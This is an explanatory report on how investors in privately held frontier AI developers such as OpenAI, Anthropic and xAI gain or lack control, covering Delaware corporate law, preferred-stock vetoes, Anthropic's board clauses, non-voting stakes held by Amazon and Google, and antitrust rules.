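# Investor control rights and contracts at privately held frontier AI developers

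## How investors gain power over a private company

Investor control rights let the people who fund a company decide or block what it does. An investor can have a large claim on a company's profits but almost no control rights, or the reverse. Investors in a private company, meaning one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, negotiate these rights when they put money in. The rights appear in the company's charter (the certificate of incorporation it files with the state), in shareholder agreements, and sometimes in what look like ordinary supply contracts.

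Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have needed unusually large amounts of private money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in one round in March 2026 (Euronews 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also used private capital to grow. Investors' power to constrain the people running these companies depends on the terms of their investments, which were mostly secret until 2026.

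### Who decides what in a Delaware company

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives shareholders much less direct control than one might expect owners to have. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board of directors elected by the shareholders manages the business or oversees those who do. *Functions And Powers Of Directors* explains that directors usually appoint the chief executive, set policy and supervise the officers' work. A shareholder who wants a new chief executive, or a slower release of a new model, therefore has to persuade the directors or replace them.

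A few acts need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's, including changing the charter, merging with another company and, under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, selling all or substantially all of the company's assets. Training a model, releasing it, or signing a multi-billion-dollar contract for chips would not ordinarily fall into any of these categories.

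By default, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win the board seats, under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*. A shareholder with 51 percent of the votes can therefore fill every seat, even if another shareholder holds the remaining 49 percent. The majority can also remove directors between elections, in most cases without giving a reason.

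The charter can change nearly all of this. It can let one class of shares elect its own director, whom only holders of that class can then remove without cause. It can also give one director more votes than another. Shareholders can sign private contracts that give their votes to a trustee or to a proxy, a person who votes on their behalf. Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 included two irrevocable proxies under which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes shares that belong to two charities. Rijo (2026) reviewed those documents on the day they came out, in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

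### Many shares, few votes

In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, an investor holds 60 and staff hold 20, all with one vote per share. The founder holds the other 20, but the charter gives those shares ten votes each.

If the company pays out $100 million, the investor receives $60 million. But at the annual meeting, the founder casts 200 of the 280 votes (71 percent) and the investor casts 60 (21 percent), so the founder chooses the whole board. If the charter is changed to let the investor's shares elect one of the five directors as a separate class, the investor's share of the profits and of the general vote stays the same, but the investor now has a director whom the founder cannot simply vote out.

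Delaware's courts have long allowed companies to give shareholders votes out of proportion to their shares. The law firm Faegre Drinker cites *Providence & Worcester Co. v. Baker*, a 1977 case in which the state's Supreme Court upheld a charter that gave shareholders one vote per share for their first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares above that. A holder of 1,050 shares therefore had 100 votes.

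Anthropic went further and separated voting rights from profit rights almost completely. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a Class N stock with a full claim on profits and no vote on general matters, held mainly by Anthropic's business partners. Anthropic also arranged to issue a single Class F share, just before its listing, to a company formed by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. Another class, also with no claim on profits, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees, elect a majority of the board.

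### Preferred stock and funding rounds

Private investors usually buy preferred stock, which is paid before the common stock that founders and staff mostly hold and often carries special voting rights. The law sets few requirements for preferred stock, so investors and the company can negotiate its terms. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*, preferred shares may have full, limited or no voting rights. They may also take priority over other shares for dividends and when the company dissolves, and they may be convertible into another class.

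Suppose an investor pays $100 million for preferred stock equal to a tenth of the company. Under typical terms, when the company is sold, the investor can either take back the $100 million before anyone else is paid or convert to common stock and take a tenth of the price. If the company sells for $300 million, a tenth is only $30 million, so the investor takes back the $100 million. If it sells for $2 billion, the investor converts and receives $200 million.

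Companies therefore tend to quote stakes "as converted", as though every holder had already converted their holdings. OpenAI (2025) used this measure when it put the stake of Microsoft, its largest corporate backer, at roughly 27 percent. The figure measures Microsoft's share of the equity, and readers cannot tell from it alone how many votes Microsoft has or which matters it can vote on.

A company sells preferred stock in rounds, usually lettered Series A, Series B and so on. Each round has its own price and may carry its own rights. One or two lead investors typically negotiate the terms, and the rest invest on similar terms. Anthropic's last private round, Series H, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. That valuation included the new money, so several investors together bought a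 little under 7 percent of the company. By the same arithmetic, investors bought about 14 percent of OpenAI for $122 billion.

These investors paid very large sums for small minority stakes. Under Delaware's default rules, none of them could elect a director with the new shares alone, so any influence they gained had to come from negotiated terms or from something else the company needed, such as chips. New funding rounds also dilute existing stakes. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would have been 32.5 percent without the company's then-recent fundraising.

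Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange cannot negotiate their terms. A private investor who brings a few billion dollars can ask for a board seat, regular financial reports or a veto over a future sale. Private investors have a reason to demand such protection at the start, when the company still needs their money, because they cannot easily sell their shares later. Anthropic's shares, for example, had no public market before November 2026, so a holder who disliked the company's direction could not quickly sell through a broker. Investors get less protection when many others want to invest, as has often been the case at OpenAI and Anthropic.

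OpenAI's leaders appear to think private ownership constrains the company less than a public listing would. When OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, it said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing and said he was happy to do the required safety work as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, 2026). Neither remark mentions investors' contract rights, so they are only weak evidence about those rights.

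### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a less common type of for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

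The public benefit corporation (PBC) form gives directors more freedom to make decisions that investors dislike. In July 2026, a Delaware court held that PBC directors who approve a change of control need not pursue only the highest price for stockholders. Greco and Guarnera (2026) call the ruling landmark guidance in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*.

But becoming a PBC does not change who elects the board or give the public a vote. Only stockholders can sue when directors strike the balance badly, and at a private PBC those suing must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI reached in November 2026, 2 percent is worth around $25 billion. At a listed PBC, $2 million of shares is enough. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law requires it to send that report only to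 stockholders. So while a PBC stays private, the people best placed to enforce its mission in court are its largest investors, who may have other priorities.

### The three developers and their investors

The money has come from a few kinds of investor with different aims. Venture and growth funds invest on behalf of others and eventually need to sell at a profit. They include Coatue, Altimeter and Dragoneer, which all backed Anthropic, and Thrive Capital, an early backer of OpenAI. Sovereign funds invest a state's wealth and can usually wait longer. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 with Coatue (Fortune, 2026), and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI.

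Cloud and chip companies are the third large source of funding, and the most entangled with the developers. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia sell AI developers the compute (chips and data-centre capacity) their models run on, so an investment can return to them as revenue. Part of Anthropic's February round came from a $15 billion commitment by Nvidia and Microsoft, in a deal under which Anthropic also agreed to buy about $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Such a supplier may care more about future sales than about the value of its stake, and it can apply pressure through the supply contract without casting a shareholder vote.

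xAI drew on a similar mix before SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed it. Its backers included Valor Equity Partners, Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority and Nvidia. It was a Nevada corporation and SpaceX is a Texas one, so the Delaware statute does not govern either. The basic pattern still holds, since, as Open Casebook, a collection of law-school texts, points out, every state has its equivalent of Delaware's rule that the board is in charge.

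| Company | Legal form | Status, 5 December 2026 | Main investors while private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware PBC under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | Private; plans to list in 2027 | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia; Thrive Capital; MGX |
| Anthropic, PBC | Delaware PBC; the LTBT elects most of the board | On Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia; Coatue, Altimeter, Dragoneer; GIC |
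| xAI | Nevada corporation until the merger | Part of SpaceX since February 2026; SpaceX listed in June 2026 | Valor Equity Partners, Fidelity; Qatar Investment Authority; Nvidia |

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its public offering, after SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still selling shares privately in November.

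### What outsiders can know about the contracts

The charter is the most reliable evidence about a company that is still private. A class of shares has only the special votes and preferences set out in the charter or in a certificate filed under it. Both documents are filed with the state, so anyone can order a copy and learn which shares elect which directors. But an investors' rights agreement (the contract on information, new shares and matters that need approval) stays in the company's files. So does a side letter, which gives one investor terms that others may not have or see.

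A stock market listing makes many of these private contracts public. Anthropic's filing came with 33 exhibits, including its charter documents, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, the agreements behind the LTBT and the founders' company, and five financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom and Google. The published versions are incomplete because US securities rules let a company black out details that it treats as confidential and that are not material. Rijo found that Anthropic had done this heavily in the commercial contracts. It withheld the revenue targets attached to Google's funding, the capacity units attached to Amazon's, chip prices and several of the prices at which debt converts into shares. A reader can see that some of the money depends on Anthropic hitting a target, but not how hard the target is to hit, which matters more for judging how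 much pressure the clause creates.

Before the exhibits appeared, outsiders had to rely on inference. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that Amazon did not disclose its percentage stake in Anthropic. It used estimates from Amazon's financial filings that put the stake in the mid-to-high teens, and court documents for Google's stake. Lawsuits are an uneven source because they expose whatever the parties happened to dispute, but the documents are usually originals.

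OpenAI remains the hardest of the three companies to assess. It filed confidentially with the US securities regulator in June. A Reuters report on Euronext explained that this procedure keeps sensitive financial details from rivals and the public while a company prepares to list. OpenAI has published summaries of its dealings with Microsoft, with a sentence or two on each term. These are reliable on the points that both companies wanted known, but they omit the wording that a dispute would depend on.

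Some information also comes from leaks. The November fundraising became public when unnamed sources told Bloomberg that investors had wired $11 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The sources did not name the investors.

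## Vetoes attached to preferred shares

An investor who cannot choose a majority of the board can still negotiate a veto, usually through a protective provision. This provision forbids the company from taking a listed action without the consent of a class of investors or of the director they elect. Buyers of preferred stock normally get a list of these provisions in the charter, and sometimes a second list in the investors' rights agreement.

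The law firm Gesmer Updegrove describes the model documents of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for US venture funds, as the starting point for most venture rounds that set a share price. The NVCA wrote them for companies much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and lawyers adapt them to each deal, but one clause in Anthropic's March 2025 charter follows the NVCA's wording closely.

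### The standard clause

The September 2023 edition of the NVCA's model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, bars the company from carrying out any listed act, directly or indirectly, unless holders of a stated percentage of the preferred stock consent first. These protective provisions apply only while a stated minimum number of preferred shares remains outstanding. They restrict only the act itself, so the board may still negotiate and approve a sale before asking the investors for consent.

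Much of the list is optional. The main entries are these:

| Act that needs consent | Why investors want a veto |
| --- | --- |
| Selling, merging or dissolving the company | The deal fixes what each class of shares receives |
| Changing the charter or bylaws (in some versions, only if the change harms the preferred stock) | The charter contains the investors' own rights |
| Issuing shares that rank equal to or ahead of theirs | The new holders would be paid alongside them or before them |
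| Borrowing above a set amount | Lenders come before all shareholders |
| Paying dividends or buying back shares | Cash leaves the company, often to holders who rank below them |
| Changing the number of directors or their votes | The investors' director could lose influence |

The veto over new shares protects an investor against new stock that would be paid first in a sale. In the earlier example, the investor recovers $100 million from a $300 million sale. If the company had sold $250 million of new, higher-ranking preferred stock before that sale, the new holders would take $250 million and the investor would get the remaining $50 million. A veto over harmful charter changes would not reliably prevent this because, as the NVCA notes, Delaware law generally does not treat creating a senior series as a change that harms the existing preferred stock. The model charter therefore lists the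 creation of a senior series separately.

Investors can lose a veto because of gaps in its wording. In *SBTS v. NRC Group Holdings* (2019), a merger converted preferred stock into common stock of a new parent holding company, and the Delaware court found that the protective provisions did not apply. The NVCA's model wording lists mergers, conversions and several similar manoeuvres to close such gaps.

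### How large a holding can block

An individual investor has a veto only if the other holders cannot reach the required percentage without its shares. If the charter requires the consent of 60 percent of the preferred stock, an investor needs more than 40 percent of that stock to block an action alone.

An early investor can lose its veto at a company that keeps raising money. In the NVCA's model charter, all preferred holders vote together, as converted to common stock. An early backer with 45 percent of the preferred stock can block under a 60 percent threshold. If a new round increases the total preferred stock by half, that backer's share falls to 30 percent and it loses the veto, even though it has sold nothing and the charter's wording has not changed. Holders who together reach the threshold can generally also waive the preferred stock's rights on behalf of the other preferred holders.

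An investor can avoid this by negotiating a separate vote for its own series. The investors in a single round, or even one holder, could then block a later deal, so the company has good reason to resist granting one.

### Acting without consent

A court may let a company's action stand even if it violated an investor's veto right. In *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical* (2010), a company had issued promissory notes without a preferred shareholder's consent, which its charter required. Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, declined to cancel the notes because money could compensate the investor, whereas cancellation might make the company insolvent.

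The NVCA responded with optional wording under which any act without the required consent is "null and void ab initio" (without effect from the start). In later cases about similar wording, Delaware's courts refused to weigh the harms in this way and treated the forbidden act as void. The company may still be able to ratify the act afterwards under a Delaware statute that covers some defective acts.

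Without that wording, a veto may not stop an AI developer from acting. A developer in a hurry to borrow for chips might go ahead without the investor's consent and pay damages later, especially if the investor would struggle to show a loss.

### Shareholders' vetoes and directors' vetoes

The model documents also let investors' directors, rather than the investors themselves, give or refuse consent. Shareholders may generally vote in their own financial interest, but a director owes duties to the company and all its stockholders, even if an investor chose that director. At a public benefit corporation, those duties go beyond profit. A fund could therefore vote against a costly safety measure that needed shareholder approval simply because it lowered the fund's return, but the fund's director could not oppose a safety measure for that reason alone.

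The NVCA calls approval by the investors' director a frequent compromise between a shareholder vote and ordinary board approval. The director's approval is also easier to get than a shareholder vote, because the director can give it at a board meeting, while a vote may require the company to collect consents from dozens of funds.

The model investors' rights agreement that the NVCA (2024) issued in April of that year has an optional list of matters for the investors' directors. It reaches further into daily management than the charter's list does. The company needs their approval to:

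- hire or dismiss executive officers, or change their pay;
- make material changes to the approved annual budget;
- take on debt outside that budget, above a set amount;
- sell or license important technology outside the ordinary course of business;
- enter a strategic partnership that commits more than a set sum, for which the form suggests $1 million.

For some other matters, the 2024 form let the parties choose whether the whole board or the investors' directors would decide. The NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025) gives the whole board several of these decisions, including those on directors' insurance and changes to staff confidentiality agreements. According to a drafting note in the agreement, these revisions to the form do not signal a shift in practice.

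In Delaware, a director's veto has to appear in the charter. Each director has one vote by default, and a director whose consent is essential has more power than the others. In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* (2015), the Court of Chancery held that only the charter can create this inequality, not a joint venture agreement or the bylaws. The NVCA's model charter therefore requires the investors' directors to approve certain matters, which are listed in the investors' rights agreement. An outsider with a copy of the charter can learn that the veto exists but not what it covers.

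For a time, it was unclear whether companies could validly grant shareholders vetoes by contract. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company gave its founder, Ken Moelis, approval rights over most of its decisions. A pension fund sued in 2023, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery held the terms void because they interfered with the board's power to manage the company. Delaware's legislature amended the corporation statute that year to let companies promise shareholders such approval rights by contract (DLA Piper, *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions*, 2026). In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling. It held that the terms were at most voidable, which meant that the company could ratify them and that a challenger could lose the right to attack them by waiting (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026). The fund had missed a three-year limit, so the court never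 decided whether the terms were lawful. Cooley expects the decision to make similar challenges harder (*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, 2026). By then the NVCA had made several promises in its model agreement subject to directors' duties. Investors should put any term they consider essential in the charter, according to *NVCA Updates Model Legal Documents to Address Moelis Ruling*.

### Anthropic's 61 percent clause

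Anthropic's March 2025 charter contained a director's veto that the board could override. As long as the preferred holders had the right to elect a director, certain board decisions could require the vote of either that director or at least 61 percent of the directors then serving. Like the NVCA's model, the charter referred to the investors' rights agreement for the list of decisions.

The threshold mattered because the LTBT could elect three of five directors, or 60 percent, so its directors fell just short and needed a fourth vote. On a board of five, 61 percent is the lowest whole-number threshold that has this effect. On a board of seven, where the LTBT elects four, the clause would require five votes.

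| Directors serving | Votes for a simple majority | Votes for 61 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 |

On boards of these sizes, the clause required an extra vote only when the number of directors was odd. Because it counted directors "then serving", a resignation could remove that requirement and a new appointment could restore it.

Under the clause, the LTBT's three directors on the five-member board could no longer act on the listed matters without the vote of at least one of the other two directors. The investor-elected director could not block a decision alone, because the other four could outvote that director with 80 percent of the board. The two directors outside the LTBT's three could block a decision together, but they could not pass one, because the LTBT's directors still had the votes to defeat any proposal.

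The clause's effect depended on the list of actions it covered, which was secret while the clause was in force. If the list resembled the National Venture Capital Association's 2024 version, it included hiring and dismissing executives, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's directors could not have removed the chief executive on their own. Companies often amend and restate these agreements when they raise money, so the one filed with Anthropic's prospectus may differ from the agreement of March 2025.

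An earlier Anthropic charter used a board supermajority to protect the LTBT instead. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that changing the terms of the LTBT's special stock required approval from at least 75 percent of the board, as well as large shareholder votes. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so the LTBT's three directors could block the change.

### The chief executive's second vote

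The March 2025 charter also gave the chief executive an extra vote when the board tied, provided the chief executive was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. A full board of five or seven cannot tie if everyone votes for or against, so the extra vote matters mainly when a seat is empty or someone abstains.

If six directors split three to three, the extra vote makes the result four to three. That would not have been enough for a decision covered by the 61 percent clause, because the charter measured proportions by votes and four of seven is 57 percent. The chief executive's side would also have needed the investor-elected director's vote.

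The conflict rule would presumably stop a chief executive from using the second vote to block their own dismissal. But the motion would still fail if the chief executive cast an ordinary vote and the board split three to three.

### What changed in September 2026

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that Anthropic dropped the 61 percent clause but kept the tie-breaking vote when it amended its charter in September 2026, ahead of its listing. The board then had seven seats, and one of the LTBT's four was empty, so the board could split evenly. If the LTBT filled that seat, its four directors would be a simple majority and could decide ordinary board matters without the investor-elected director.

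loops found one remaining power for that director in the charter. If the director does not approve certain share issues, such as those under a new staff stock plan, anti-dilution terms can apply. In the NVCA's model, terms of this kind lower the price at which preferred stock converts into common stock after the company issues new shares cheaply. If an investor paid $100 a share and the conversion price falls from $100 to $80, each preferred share converts into 1.25 common shares instead of one. The company can still issue the shares, but common holders end up with a smaller part of the company than they would otherwise have had.

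loops thought that the investors' rights agreement, then still unpublished, probably gave the director other powers. Under the 2015 ruling, a director's veto that appeared only in that agreement would have been open to challenge, though the 2024 amendment may have changed this.

### When investors lose their vetoes

In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) studied 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies. The contracts often tied control to performance. If a company did badly, the investors obtained full control. As results improved, the entrepreneur kept or gained more control rights. If the company did very well, the investors kept their share of the profits but gave up most of their control rights.

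Those investments date from before 2000, and the finding concerns control rights in general, not vetoes alone. Still, it suggests that investors in a fast-growing AI developer should expect their formal powers to shrink when the company is doing best. This is a problem for anyone who hopes investors will restrain a developer, because a company with a very capable model and rising revenue is the most likely to be doing well by this measure.

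Under the model charter, preferred holders can lose their vetoes in several ways. Those who convert to common stock give up their class votes, and once too few preferred shares remain, the protective provisions lapse for everyone. An optional "pay-to-play" term converts some or all of an investor's preferred stock into common stock if the investor puts too little into later rounds. At companies that raise tens of billions of dollars at a time, few early investors could invest enough to meet a demanding version of that term.

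### What a veto cannot reach

A veto lets investors block a listed act, but not force the company to act. A shareholder who wants a developer to spend more on safety testing can use a right to refuse a merger only to bargain for it.

Some charters let preferred investors demand that the company buy back their shares on a set date, but this right can be weak. The NVCA explains that Delaware rulings suggest the board has wide discretion over how much money the company can spare for this, even when it could legally pay. In a 2017 case, the Court of Chancery suggested that directors might breach their duties by making the payments instead of growing the business. The NVCA's remedy is an optional interest charge of around 12 percent a year that rises by a percentage point each month, which makes delay expensive but leaves the decision to the board.

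None of the standard vetoes covers training or releasing a model. The closest are in the 2024 list of vetoes for investors' directors. If a training run cost far more than planned, the change to the annual budget could need their approval. A run already in the approved budget would not need it. To stop such a run, the investors' directors would have to object when the board set the budget, and only some versions of the form give them a veto then.

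The entry on licensing technology exempts ordinary product sales and licences, and this exemption would normally cover paid access to a model. The veto might apply if a company let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Earlier NVCA forms also restricted changes to a company's principal business and moves into new lines of business. Investors might have invoked that restriction when a research laboratory began selling products, but the NVCA replaced it with the budget test because the wording was ambiguous.

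The veto over new shares probably gives investors in AI developers the most leverage, because these companies need money so often. Holders who can block the next round can ask for something in exchange for their consent, including promises unrelated to shares. But a developer that cannot raise money may fall behind its rivals, which would make the blocking investors' own shares less valuable. When new investors offer a much higher price per share, most existing holders have little reason to refuse.

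## Board seats, observers and shares without votes

A board seat lets an investor take part when the directors choose the chief executive, set the budget and decide what to propose, while a veto applies only after the company has proposed something. At Anthropic, the two companies that had paid in the most before the listing had neither a board seat nor a vote.

### How an investor gets a seat

The most secure way for an investor to get a board seat is through a charter provision that lets the holders of one class of stock elect a director. But the whole class votes on that seat, so if forty funds hold the preferred stock, the fund that led the round may not have enough votes to choose the director.

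An investor with a minority of the preferred stock can secure a board seat through a voting agreement, a contract in which shareholders promise one another to vote for particular candidates. For example, the charter might let preferred stockholders elect one director, and the agreement might require all of them to vote for whomever the lead investor names. A lead investor with 10 percent of the preferred stock can then fill the seat every time, usually for as long as it keeps a minimum number of shares. Outsiders can learn from the charter that the seat exists, but not who has the right to fill it, because the voting agreement normally stays private.

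A contractual right to nominate a director is weaker. The company promises to put the investor's candidate on the board's recommended list, but shareholders can still reject that person. If the founders hold most of the votes, the investor also needs them to promise to vote for the candidate.

### Directors and observers

Some investors get an observer instead of a board seat. An observer may attend board meetings and usually speak, but not vote. Microsoft briefly had one at OpenAI. The right to an observer comes from a contract, so its scope varies from deal to deal.

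A director has a vote and a legal right to see the company's records for purposes related to the role. A Delaware board can act without a meeting only if every director consents, so one director can force a discussion even when certain to lose the vote. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Delaware's Court of Chancery explained that a shareholder whose representative sits on the board is generally entitled to the same information as that director. An observer is entitled only to the papers specified in the contract.

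Unlike a director, an observer does not have a director's duties and can ordinarily work for the investor alone. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a US federal appeals court refused to treat two observers like directors under a securities law that makes directors liable for misleading statements. The observers could not vote, their loyalty was to the firm that had placed them, and shareholders could not remove them.

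Observers and directors also face different rules on when they must leave a meeting. Observer contracts typically let the company exclude the observer when the board discusses trade secrets, legal advice or a matter in which the investor has a conflict of interest. Legal advice is included because the company can lose its right to keep the advice confidential if an outsider is present. Delaware law does not automatically require a conflicted director to leave. But a deal is harder to challenge if informed directors with no interest in it approve it, so the conflicted director usually steps aside. If the director refuses, the board can hand the matter to a committee of other directors.

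A director appointed by a cloud company would miss many of the discussions that matter most to that company. If Google had held a board seat at Anthropic, its director would have had to stay out of negotiations over Google's chips, and probably out of talks with Amazon.

### Anthropic's board before the listing

loops worked out who had elected each of Anthropic's directors as of October 2026, a few weeks before the listing:

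| Who elected them | Seats | Directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Voting preferred stockholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The LTBT | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

Anthropic stated that the LTBT had appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The company's announcement about Liddell did not say which body chose him, so loops inferred which one did by elimination. Jay Kreps, an earlier LTBT appointee, had created the vacancy by resigning in May. loops presumed that Kreps had a conflict of interest.

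Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture fund that led Anthropic's $450 million Series C round in 2023. Investors in later rounds put in many times that amount, but the voting preferred stock still elected only one director, who had one of the board's six votes in October. The seat let investors follow the board's discussions and try to persuade other directors, but they needed other directors' votes to decide anything.

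By late 2024 the LTBT had the right to elect three of Anthropic's five directors, with one seat each for the preferred and the voting common holders, according to the charter that AI Lab Watch analysed. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates its right to elect four to February 2026. When Liddell joined that month, the five existing directors Anthropic listed were the two Amodeis, Razavi, Kreps and Hastings. Only Kreps and Hastings were known LTBT appointees. Unless the LTBT had elected one of the Amodeis, it had left a seat unused while the company was growing very quickly.

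### Amazon's and Google's stakes

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic before the listing and Google about $23 billion. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, but none of those shares could vote on general matters. Google's stake includes about $10 billion of shares it bought alongside the offering.

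While Anthropic was private, Amazon held non-voting preferred stock and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon had already converted some of the notes into preferred stock. Fortune also reports, citing court documents, that Google's stake was about 14 percent and capped by contract at 15 percent.

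Some of Amazon's notes could convert only while its stake was at or below 12 percent, but Amazon could waive that limit. It chose not to for the listing, although full conversion would have raised its stake to 23.6 percent. The limit gives Anthropic little protection because Amazon can lift it alone, so it probably served some purpose of Amazon's own.

Accounting may partly explain such arrangements. US rules presume that an investor with 20 percent or more of a company's votes has significant influence over it, and such an investor generally records its share of the company's losses. Non-voting stock helps an investor avoid that treatment. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon recorded $62.9 billion of gains on its private holdings, chiefly its Anthropic stock, between January and September 2026.

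Anthropic had its own reason to withhold votes from Amazon and Google, which sell AI models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners are at once its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A large block of votes would have given these competitors a say in electing directors and approving a sale of the company.

### Why competition law favoured shares without votes

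Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions where the competing sales are small. Putting a Google executive on Anthropic's board would clearly have risked breaking this rule. The US antitrust agencies also believe a company can break it by sending different people to represent it on two competing boards.

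Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft until he left OpenAI's in March 2023, and Musk later challenged that overlap in a lawsuit. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department told the court that a director's resignation does not automatically end such a claim. They also suggested that an observer could raise the same problem, which made observer seats less attractive to a cloud company.

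The ban on shared directors explains the lack of board seats better than the lack of voting rights. Merger law may explain the latter. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a buyer must generally notify the US antitrust agencies and wait before acquiring voting shares worth more than about $130 million. The requirement does not cover shares that carry no vote for directors, so Amazon and Google could invest billions in non-voting stock without that delay.

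In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, which is a much lower bar than majority control. Its guidance treats more than 25 percent of the votes as likely to confer such influence and allows it to examine holdings of 15 percent or more. Google's ceiling was also 15 percent, though that may be a coincidence. The CMA reached a different result in each of the three main partnerships:

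- In September 2024 it found that it could not review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small. It did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence.
- In November 2024 it decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.
- In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved up to actual control of its commercial policy. Without such a change, there was no new merger to review.

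The Google decision is the best evidence that non-voting stock worked for regulatory purposes, and the Amazon decision is sometimes misread as evidence of the same thing. In the Microsoft decision, by contrast, the CMA found that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy even though it had no voting director there, partly because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computing capacity.

In January 2024 the FTC, under its chair Lina Khan, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the cloud companies had obtained significant equity and, in some cases, rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions or to receive exclusive treatment. The strength of these rights varied between partnerships. Staff warned that the deals could give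 the cloud companies sensitive information and make it costly for a developer to switch suppliers. The report did not conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal or that a cloud company controlled a developer.

Khan has since left the FTC, but in November 2026 she told Axios that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reports. Taking away the votes did not remove those conflicts, because Amazon and Google still profit both when Anthropic does well and when their own models win customers from it.

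### Votes separated from charitable shares

The two irrevocable proxies that Rijo found among Anthropic's exhibits, which let Dario Amodei vote two charities' shares, also separate votes from ownership.

A shareholder can normally cancel a proxy at any time, but Delaware law makes it irrevocable if the document provides for this and its holder has a sufficient interest in the shares or the company. The charities keep the financial value of their stock, but they cannot take back the vote just because they dislike how Amodei uses it.

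Such proxies could matter more as Anthropic's co-founders give money away. They have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth (Dina, 2026, *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’: Anthropic founders seek control*). A charity that receives a voting share would ordinarily receive its vote too, and might have its own views on AI safety or on when to sell the company. With a proxy in favour of a founder, the founder votes the share instead of the charity.

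### Investor seats at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's investors have had even less formal say in choosing directors. Before the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit's directors controlled the for-profit business (Fortune, 2026). Since then, the OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint and replace all the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, so investors need its agreement to put anyone on that board. No investor is publicly known to have a guaranteed seat.

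An investor without a board vote can still influence a board's decision, as Microsoft did after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the threat was believable because Microsoft was willing to hire them. The board reversed its decision.

Much less is known about xAI. Its 2023 Nevada incorporation papers named Musk as the only director. Later investors may have negotiated board seats or observers, but no such right is publicly known. SpaceX now owns xAI, and according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026), Musk has about 42 percent of SpaceX's cash-flow rights and more than 80 percent of its votes. These figures describe SpaceX after its listing, so they don't show what xAI's investors could do before the merger.

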